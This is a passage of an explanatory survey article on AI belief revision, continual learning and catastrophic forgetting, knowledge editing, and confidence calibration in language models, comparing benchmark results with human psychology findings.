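Among the 2025 models, average scores rose steadily with price in 25 worlds but not in the other 18. The researchers take the 18 exceptions as a sign of limits that more computing power alone won't remove. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because most of the 18 worlds were either very easy or very hard, which left little room for scores to differ, and the five models differ in much more than price. Scores may also have risen since Claude Opus 4.6, given how quickly frontier models improved at the similar games in ARC-AGI-3 during 2026.

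### Do AI scientists use their evidence?

Scientists must not only notice surprising results but also look for results that could prove their hypotheses wrong. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues analysed more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific areas. In one simulated task, the agent has a small amount of liquid and must choose chemical tests to work out which ions it contains. The models were GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B (2025), each in two harnesses.

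The researchers labelled each step in the agents' written records, using categories such as proposing a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence and updating a belief, and then examined how the steps were connected. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent changed a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26% of the records, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%.

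The 26% is a share of all records, not of the occasions when evidence refuted a belief, and an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. Unused evidence was most common, at 82%, in tasks where the agent mainly had to follow a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. In tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, the rate was still high, at 60%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models studied, also did the labelling. Its labels may contain errors, and they cover only the reasoning the agents wrote down. It is also unclear how often human scientists' notes would show the same gaps.

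The scores are separate evidence of a problem, since even the best combination of model and harness scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion task and a molecule-identification task. Giving agents the first steps of an earlier successful run did not help on these tasks. They improved only when given almost the whole run, which suggests that a bad start was not the main problem.

### Confirmation bias in people and models

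In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. Many guessed a rule such as "numbers that go up by two" and tested it only with examples that fitted, such as 8, 10, 12. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying a set such as 1, 2, 3 would have shown the guess was wrong. Only six students found the rule without first announcing an incorrect one.

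People also judge evidence by whether it agrees with them. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and both reported that their views had become stronger.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) tested nine language models for one form of what psychologists call confirmation bias. The researchers generated conversations about invented things so that the models could not answer from memory. Suppose that kitylus normally glow and that Atool is a kitylu. A model should conclude that Atool glows, then reverse its answer if it learns that Atool belongs to a kind of kitylu that does not glow. In one set of conversations, the researchers also asked after each new fact whether it had strengthened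 the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

They took cases where a model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after two kinds of new fact:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after contradicting facts

The gap is zero if a model is equally accurate after supporting and contradicting facts. In conversations about general rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning had a gap of 0.935, because it was right about 97% of the time after supporting facts and 3.5% of the time after contradicting ones. Its gap was 0.25 in conversations about properties that things inherit from a larger category. The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and task that the researchers could test.

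When the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no", a model is marked wrong either for keeping "yes" or for switching to "unknown". GPT-5.1 kept its initial answer in 43% of the conversations about general rules where the correct answer changed.

Some models labelled the new fact correctly but often still failed to give the right new answer. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of contradicting facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right new answer in only 20.3% of those cases. For Llama-3.1-70B, an older model from 2024, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

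The models may have understood less than those labels suggest. Their ability to recognise contradicting facts depended too heavily on the order of two questions to be a stable understanding of the evidence. When the researchers asked about the fact's effect before asking for the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at recognising contradicting facts fell from 97% to 26%, and other models also got much worse.

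The models' bias resembles the human one, but Sadhu and colleagues did not give the conversations to people, so the results don't show which is stronger. The causes may also differ. People often defend opinions because they have a stake in them, but that seems unlikely to explain why a model defends the claim that Atool glows.

### When a reason is withdrawn

A conclusion can still be right when the original reason for it turns out to be wrong. Suppose an employer must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority and the highest score. If the employer then learns that B does not have priority, B is still the right choice because of the score.

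*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on problems like this in November 2026. All the models answered correctly at first. After the researchers withdrew the statement about priority, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. They apparently often treated the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason against B. Some of their explanations left the candidate who had lost priority out of the comparison.

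This is the opposite of the error in the study by Sadhu and colleagues, where models kept conclusions they should have dropped. Models may make both errors because they react to the wording of an update instead of working out its consequences. The earlier study offers some evidence for this: after a conclusion had already been defeated, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 83.9% of irrelevant but negative-sounding facts as weakening it further. The explanation is tentative because the two studies mostly tested different models on different tasks. In another of Park and colleagues' tests, which involved tracking a changing situation, models did slightly worse when the answer should change.

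Over-revision also appears in *MuSeToM* (2026), a test about other people's beliefs. In one story, Noor thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk, then tastes the foam and finds it almond-like, which is a good reason to change her mind. But models also tended to say that a character should change a belief when the new clue was weak or indirect.

People more often make the reverse mistake and keep a belief after the reason for it has disappeared. In a 1975 experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and were told that they had done very well or very badly. The experimenters then revealed that they had decided this feedback in advance, regardless of the participants' answers. Participants who had received good feedback still rated their own ability higher than those who had received bad feedback did.

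### Three months of news

Puzzles with invented facts make errors easy to measure, but evidence about real events is scattered, ambiguous and mixed with irrelevant material. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents revise forecasts with this kind of evidence. The agents went through January to March 2026 one simulated day at a time. Each day they could search news articles published up to that date and change their forecasts on 330 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Nepal. The events all happened after the models' training data ended.

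An agent can name several possible outcomes for a question and give each a probability *p*. Its score is

1 − the sum of (*p* − *r*)² over all outcomes

where *r* is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. If the agent did not name the correct outcome, that outcome counts with *p* = 0. Certainty in the right answer scores 1, certainty in a wrong one scores −1, and making no forecast scores 0. Goel and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 named five candidates in Nepal, with probabilities of 34%, 18%, 12%, 8% and 5%. This forecast would score about 0.51 if the favourite became prime minister and −0.17 if someone who was not on the list did.

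The five agents used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus. All became more accurate as news arrived, though not all improved on the score that accounts for probabilities. GPT-5.5 did best, and by the end it ranked the correct outcome first on 24.8% of questions. Without new articles it reached only 17.9%, so it clearly used the news.

The agent did not make full use of the new evidence. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 each question separately on the day before the answer became known, with no earlier forecast to revise, it was right 31.2% of the time. Starting fresh was therefore more accurate than updating forecasts over three months. Old forecasts may have held the agent back, but dividing its attention among hundreds of questions probably did too.

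Another experiment tested the influence of old forecasts more directly by starting all five agents with the poor forecasts that Qwen3.6 Plus had made, which they could then revise. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, but no agent finished with a score above zero, even though they were told that their forecasts were scoring badly. They could have reached zero by withdrawing every forecast on the first day.

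Goel and colleagues saw models treat explanations and lessons from their own earlier notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. Yet the three models they tested without notes did worse. When a search found only weak or outdated evidence, agents with notes often kept a sensible earlier estimate, while those without notes were more likely to switch to a plausible but unsupported alternative.

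Models can also rely too heavily on the more distant past. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes agents, some using Claude Opus 4.6, that kept to historical patterns after circumstances had changed.

In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found that people who made frequent, small changes to their forecasts were more accurate than those who made rare, large ones. Among the AI models in FutureSim, GLM 5.1 made the fewest updates and performed poorly, while DeepSeek V4 Pro updated its forecasts on almost every question and improved substantially.

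On several questions that Polymarket, a prediction market, also covered, GPT-5.5's forecasts moved much as the market's did. They were sometimes ahead of the market, as with the winner of the Super Bowl, and sometimes much worse, as with the Grammy awards. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 language models forecast better than the typical member of the public on another test, ForecastBench, but not as well as "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record. GPT-4.5's average error was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, so the gap may have narrowed or closed since.

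### What makes models revise better?

Written reasoning often helps. Qwen3-32B had a bias gap of 0.67 on general rules when it answered directly, but 0.01 when it could reason at length first. With brief reasoning, the models in Park and colleagues' study improved from 46.7% to 74.5% on priority problems where the answer should stay the same. However, GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, still had a gap of 0.67 on general rules.

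Park and colleagues found that telling models to reconsider, for example by checking the remaining evidence, improved accuracy by about three percentage points on average when the answer should stay the same. Training models on similar problems produced much larger gains, but these carried over only partly to other kinds of problem. The models may have learned to handle a particular type of evidence withdrawal better than they learned the general principle.

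A harness can also require an agent to keep track of its beliefs. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that saves rules about its environment after testing them. In one simulated household, it learned that cooling an object requires holding it in front of the open fridge. It formed the rule with bread, confirmed it with lettuce, and later corrected a mistaken assumption about how cooling worked by using the rule to cool a mug. Of the agents compared, it had the highest success rate in every setting of both simulated environments.

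Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, applied the same idea to research on crystal structures. Their harness gives every hypothesis a probability, which can change only when the agent attaches evidence that passes a check. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above, or refuted at 0.2 or below. In one case, GPT-5.5 proposed a hypothesis at 0.35 and later refuted it at 0.16. By Bayes' rule, that change is right if the evidence was nearly three times as likely when the hypothesis was false as when it was true.

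GPT-5.5 regularly recorded changes of belief in three runs with the new harness, but never in three runs with an ordinary planning harness. It also used the new harness more fully than older or smaller models did. Some of the difference between harnesses comes from their design, because only the new one prompts the agent for probabilities, and the comparison does not show that the agent's conclusions were more accurate. Ríos-García and colleagues had found that choosing between two ordinary harnesses made little difference to performance, but neither of those required an agent to record its beliefs in this way.

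The agent changed its mind in both directions, but it never overturned a hypothesis that it had first rated above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that it may have given high ratings only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested its favourites hard enough. An experiment that planted a few false hypotheses with high starting probabilities could help distinguish between these explanations.

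## Can AI keep learning after it has been trained?

The agents that revised their beliefs kept notes because their models' weights stayed fixed. A language model can hold new information in its context window, in external notes, or in its weights. Similarly, a cook who finds that an oven runs cold can remember it for the evening, tape a note to the oven door, or use the oven until adjusting for it becomes a habit.

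| Place | How long it lasts | What it costs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the session ends or the context fills up | Processing a growing text for every answer, though stored calculations reduce this | The model relies too much on recent material |
| Notes or a database | Until someone changes or deletes it | Writing, searching and checking entries | An entry is wrong or out of date, or the search misses it |
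| Weights | Until further training changes them | Training, then testing what else has changed | New training damages old knowledge |

Most chatbots get new weights only when their developer releases a new version. Until then, their knowledge from training stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends.

### How new training erases old knowledge

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it soon got the first sums wrong. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new task adjusts each weight to reduce the error on that task, even if an old task relies on the same weight.

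A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies its first input by *w*₁ and its second by *w*₂, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1. In the old task, the inputs are 1 and 1, and the model correctly answers 2. In the new task, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the model answers 1 when the correct answer is 3.

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. The second input is 0, so only *w*₁ changes. If each step halves the remaining error, *w*₁ goes from 1 to 2, 2.5, 2.75 and on towards 3, and the new task's answer improves. But the old task's answer goes from 2 to 3, 3.5, 3.75 and on towards 4. Training doesn't correct this because the old example is no longer in the data.

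The weights *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1 would solve both tasks. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) groups the main remedies into three families. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which here gives those two weights. A second family penalises changes to weights that matter for old tasks. If the penalty here counts as much as the new error, *w*₁ stops at 2 and both answers are wrong by 1, so the model has half learned the new task and half forgotten the old one. The third family adds new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. An extra weight of 2, used only for the new task, solves both tasks, but the system then has to recognise which task it is facing.

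### Replay without the old data

Replay usually requires the original training data, which is often enormous or secret. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had models generate a substitute. They trained a tiny language model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding with only the last three digits kept. With ordinary training, the model lost its ability to do the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. In another run, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks before each new task began. Mixing these examples into the new training data eliminated the forgetting.

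For larger models, they minimised

error on the new task + *λ* × change in the model's predictions on replayed text

where *λ* sets how strongly training protects old knowledge. They used this to teach Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given nothing except the marker that opens a text, the model produced passages resembling its original training data, such as a fairy tale or the start of a program. Replaying these almost entirely prevented losses on tests of science and general knowledge.

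The method works only if the model has room for more information. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens of text, about 17,000 per weight, until it was close to full. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. The researchers also found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started out equally good. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a service that updates models from their experience in use, cites an earlier finding that forgetting gets worse as models get larger. The two results may be compatible, because larger models usually start with more knowledge to lose.

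Forgetting may also be concentrated in a small part of the network. A language model has a set of weights for each token it can output. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) found that most of the damage occurs in the weights for tokens that are rare in the new text. This is plausible because every training example pushes down the scores of the tokens that did not come next, and a token that never appears in the new text is never pushed back up. A small change to the training procedure removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights; the eighth was unstable. The change needs no old data. Combining it with replay removed about 80% of the forgetting in a test on Korean text.

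### Twenty facts, one at a time

To learn from daily use, a model would need many small updates, each changing weights that earlier updates had already changed. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, twenty invented facts one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions required the model to use the facts as well as repeat them, for example by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

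When the researchers taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. Retention depended most on how they taught the later facts. In a follow-up with one original fact and ten later ones, accuracy on the original was 44% to 48% after varied later training and 8% to 9% after repetitive later training, regardless of how they had taught the original. Repetition also changed the model's weights more, which may explain part of the difference.

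Even the better method, teaching with varied examples, harmed the model's unrelated abilities. After twenty facts, its score on a set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81% to 62%. A person picks up far more than twenty facts in an ordinary week. However, the study covers only small models and did not use replay, which might have prevented some of the loss.

### Changing one fact and its consequences

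Knowledge editing tries to avoid broad retraining by changing only the weights behind one fact. When Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, an editor could look for the weights that made a model complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with the Paris club, and change them to produce "Inter Miami". The model's answers about which league he plays in and which country he lives in should then change too, but its answer about where he was born should not. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*.

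A database could look up Messi's club and then the club's league, so correcting the club would also correct the league. A language model may instead have learned from separate sentences that Messi plays for a Paris club and that he plays in the French league, so changing the first association does not necessarily change the second. Models can even store a fact in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

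Cohen and colleagues tested several kinds of ripple effect. After an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe, a model should also list Prince as Nicholas's brother. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, it should include Nicholas when asked for the siblings of the label's founder. It should still identify Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister and give his mother's name correctly.

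The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Three editing methods still averaged 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the kind of fact. One of them, ROME, scored 48.7% with the original LLaMA model on edits to randomly chosen facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored 82.5%.

In a sample of ROME's failures with LLaMA, the model gave the answer that followed from the old fact only about a fifth of the time. More often it replied with something like "unknown" or gave a new wrong answer.

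All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer methods address ripple effects directly. ChainEdit, for example, uses logical rules to find related facts that also need editing. But edits may hide an old fact without removing it. In a 2026 study cited by O'Neill and colleagues, blocking less than a tenth of the edited weights undid more than 70% of the edits made by ROME and a related method.

### When a document contradicts the training

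Putting new facts in the prompt works only if the model accepts them over what it learned in training. How readily it should do so depends on the source and on how quickly that kind of fact goes out of date. If an office changes hands every four years on average, at a constant rate, the chance that an 18-month-old answer is wrong is

1 − e^(−1.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 31%

A birthplace, on the other hand, never changes, so a document that gives a new one is probably mistaken.

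Models often follow a document included in the prompt. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, most of the facts contradicted common knowledge, yet the original model gave the relevant fact in 91% of its answers when the prompt contained it and 4% when it did not. This can introduce errors. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models documents with deliberately falsified details, and the models replaced their own correct answers with the false ones more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false detail was wildly implausible or when they were confident in their original answer.

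The same caution can lead a model to reject true news. In November 2025, TechCrunch reported that Gemini 3 had rejected the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's statement that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles, it replied that he had faked them. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool, and it accepted the date once it could search.

A model's training data contains no reports of events after the cutoff, so real events from after that date can look as unfamiliar as invented ones. People who return from several months at sea expect to have missed some news, but a model can make the same allowance only if it has the current date or a way to look it up.

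### Are notes and long contexts enough?

Some researchers think AI systems can learn what they need without changing their weights. *DYNA* (2026) stores new information in an external network of linked facts, so the model itself never changes and catastrophic forgetting can't occur. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that broad training and long contexts might be enough even if nobody solves continual learning.

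Patel had argued the opposite in a 2025 essay. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending the student away, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No notes, however detailed, would let a beginner play well at the first attempt. The analogy is stronger for skills that are hard to put into words than for facts and rules, which make up most of what current tests measure.

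*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve over a series of related problems. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers such quirks needs fewer exploratory queries later. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

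The researchers ran each system with and without memory of the earlier problems and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If memory raises a score from 20 to 40 out of a possible 100, the gain is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its earlier work in its context, had an average gain of 25.4%. When the same model kept its own notes instead, its gain was 18.2%.

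GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full record and 7.8% with its own notes. Mem0, which automatically saves and retrieves memories, gained 20.2%. ACE, a more elaborate memory system, gained only 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for the full record. In the database task, agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

The full record has an advantage here because each series has only tens of problems, and most of them fit in the context. An assistant that works for a year would produce far too much text for that. The study tested no methods that change weights, and it came out in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

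Notes seem to work better when the system tests them. *EvoBelief* stores rules in the form "under condition C, action A has result Y" and lets a rule guide decisions only after it has held up in separate episodes, with different objects and in independent tests. If a counterexample appears, the system first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. It stops using the rule to guide decisions if too little evidence is left, and retires the rule if repeated counterexamples leave no supporting evidence.

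In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, these rules raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% and GPT-5.4's from 44.8% to 76.1%, compared with a version of the same system that could not use learned rules. When both versions also had a memory of past actions, the gains shrank from 24 and 31 percentage points to 11 and 22, so the memory supplied some of the same information as the rules.

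EvoBelief also adapted to change in a series of small puzzles, where the key that opened a door switched from blue to green halfway through without warning. In one version of the puzzles, it succeeded in 78% of episodes before the switch and 82% after it, while EvoBelief without learned rules almost never succeeded. In a simulated laboratory, the system had to discover a formula linking a crystal's properties to a reactor's settings. With GPT-5.4, it completed 10 of 12 standard cases and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the three competing systems completed none.

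In all these worlds, the system could check the result of an action from text and confirm a rule just by counting successes. Where results vary by chance, as they do in much of real life, it would need statistical tests instead.

### Sleep and human memory

People also keep what they learn in more than one place. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common account in which the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records the day's experiences, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns general patterns more slowly. During deep sleep, the brain replays recent experiences, which helps move what matters into long-term storage. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly argued in 1995 that the brain needs both systems because learning new things too quickly in the neocortex would overwrite old knowledge.

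Behrouz and colleagues compare a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but cannot form new lasting memories. The best-known patient, Henry Molaison, lost this ability after surgery in 1953 removed much of his hippocampus. He still improved over several days at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he did not remember practising. A model with fixed weights and no notes does not retain a memory of practising or any skill gained from it.

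One system, developed largely at Google, has a sleep phase with two parts. First it activates spare weights and trains them to reproduce what the faster-changing parts of the network have learned. Then it "dreams" by writing its own practice material, selecting the most useful pieces and training on them.

In one test, a model had to answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see. It got 31.9% right before studying and 33.4% after ordinary training on a single passage. SEAL, an earlier method in which the model also writes its own training material, reached 46.7%, and the sleep system reached 48.9%. With 200 passages, the sleep system scored 46.2% and SEAL 43.2%. Without the practice material from dreaming, the sleep system's scores fell to about 36%, so most of the gain came from that material. Even the best version got more than half the questions wrong, though a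 person with the passage in front of them would find them easy.

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* was still promoting the approach as a way for models to keep learning new facts after release. Researchers are trying similar ideas in robotics. According to NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), Yann LeCun and three colleagues at New York University built a world model that adjusts while planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected.

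Human memory also suffers from interference. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had people learn a list of word pairs, then a second list that paired the same first words with new second words. After thorough practice on the second list, people could still recall about half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen used this result to argue that their network forgot far more severely than people do. Sleep seems to protect memories partly by preventing interference. In a 1924 study by Jenkins and Dallenbach, two students remembered more nonsense syllables after sleeping than after the same number of hours awake.

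A memory may persist even when someone cannot recall it. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he relearned forgotten lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them. O'Neill and colleagues found something similar in the language model Qwen3-4B. Training on a fact raised the probability the model gave to a statement of that fact, and typically about 69% of this increase remained when the model could no longer answer any question about the fact. About two-thirds of the model's wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later.

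## Does AI know what it can and cannot do?

Training leaves gaps in every model's knowledge and skill. A gap does less harm if the model can detect it, because the model can then decline the question or warn the user. Researchers usually test this ability by asking a model how likely it is to be right and comparing its estimates with how often it is right.

### Three ways to score confidence

Calibration error measures the distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups of similar confidence, such as all those between 70% and 80%, and calculate

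calibration error = the sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no groups. Let *p* be the stated confidence in an answer, and let *o* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For *N* answers,

Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × the sum of (*p* − *o*)²

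Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It compares a randomly chosen right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = P(the right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(both have the same confidence)

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer received more confidence than every wrong one.

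Suppose a model always states 80% confidence and succeeds half the time. Each right answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so its Brier score, the average, is 0.34. A second model that gives the same answers but always states 50% scores 0.25. The second model is perfectly calibrated, but neither model discriminates, because each states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. A third model also succeeds half the time, but states 90% for every right answer and 60% for every wrong one.

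| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% for right answers, 60% for wrong ones | 0.35 | 0.185 | 1 |

The third model has the worst calibration, since 60% is far too high for answers that are always wrong. It is still the most useful of the three, because a user who notices the pattern can ignore every answer below 90%. Users can correct for poor calibration once they have seen enough results, but they can't correct for poor discrimination, because the confidence scores lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

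### Confidence in answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published in 2022 by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced two methods that later studies built on. In the first, the researchers asked a model whether an answer it had given was true, and took the probability it assigned to the word "true" as its confidence. In the second, they trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it knew the answer. Larger models did better. The trained predictions carried over partly to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated there.

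Kadavath and colleagues read these probabilities from the network's output layer, which chatbot users don't see. When a chatbot states a percentage, it generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that probabilities from the output layer usually distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones better than stated percentages do. A network may therefore have information about its own uncertainty that doesn't appear in its text.

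Stated confidence is still informative. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publicly registering their analysis plan. The models' average confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were right.

That nine-point gap is an average, and the gap varied between tests. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from an American law school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right. Most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which they found easy. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise when confidence responds too little to difficulty. Someone who states 75% confidence on every test will be overconfident where 60% of their answers are right and underconfident where 95%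 are. The average gap therefore depends on the mix of tests, and a harder set would have made the same models look worse.

Michael and colleagues wrote questions about lifespan to vary difficulty without changing anything else. A model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and estimates the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models' estimates averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their estimates averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

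Reasoning models were much better calibrated on these questions, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models. OpenAI's o3 had an average stated confidence of 54.1% and an actual probability of 54.2%. For Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, the figures were 79.8% and 53.0%. The reasoning models were also mostly newer and larger. They may have used life tables from their training data to calculate the probability, and such a calculation is impossible for most questions.

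### When a model may decline to answer

Many tests require an answer to every question. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced one that lets models decline. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test's main score is

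net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

Declining costs nothing, so a model that refused every question would score zero.

A second measure, the hallucination rate, covers only the questions that a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals)

A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still answer more questions correctly. Suppose one model gets 80 questions out of 100 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its hallucination rate is the 12 wrong answers divided by the 20 questions it didn't get right, or 60%. Another gets 40 right, gets 3 wrong and declines 57, for a rate of 5%. The first model has the better net score (right minus wrong), 68 against 37, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually guesses instead of declining.

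The current results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* show a similar contrast. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, so about 12% of its answers must be wrong. That is more than half of the questions it does not get right. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, treats that figure as an error rate on all factual questions, but if the model got half of them right, its errors would be only about 2% of all questions. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but the model is so small that this probably reflects frequent refusals more than knowledge.

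Progress has been fast. When the test came out in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a positive score and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13. The rise from 13 to 67 came even though version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy. But the net score combines knowledge with restraint, so the rise alone doesn't show how much better models have become at recognising what they don't know.

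### People and chatbots on the same questions

People are a poor standard for self-knowledge. Michael and colleagues explain that psychologists distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you are better than others. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 93% of American participants rated their driving skill above the median. Overprecision is being too sure that you know the truth. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges they were 98% sure contained various quantities, more than 40% of the ranges did not contain the true value.

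The least skilled people may misjudge themselves most. In a 1999 paper, Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that participants in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored, on average, at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Part of this gap can be statistical. If everyone guesses that their own rank is close to average, those at the bottom will guess too high and those at the top too low.

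*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots on five tasks between 2023 and 2025. Two tasks involved predictions, with 502 people forecasting American football games and 106 forecasting Oscar winners. The chatbots of the time were about as well calibrated as people or better. On the football games, ChatGPT-3.5's stated confidence averaged 67.1%, and it was right 66.4% of the time. But neither people's confidence nor ChatGPT's distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.52 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance). The chatbot figures are rough because each chatbot forecast the games only once a week for nine or ten weeks.

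In the other three tasks, participants predicted how well they would do, then estimated how well they had done. In the first, 164 people had 15 seconds each to identify 20 quick sketches. In the second, 110 people answered 22 trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. In the third, another 110 people answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, based on data that was not online. The chatbots repeated the sketch task 30 times and the other two 100 times.

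| Task | Participant | Right | Expected beforehand | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
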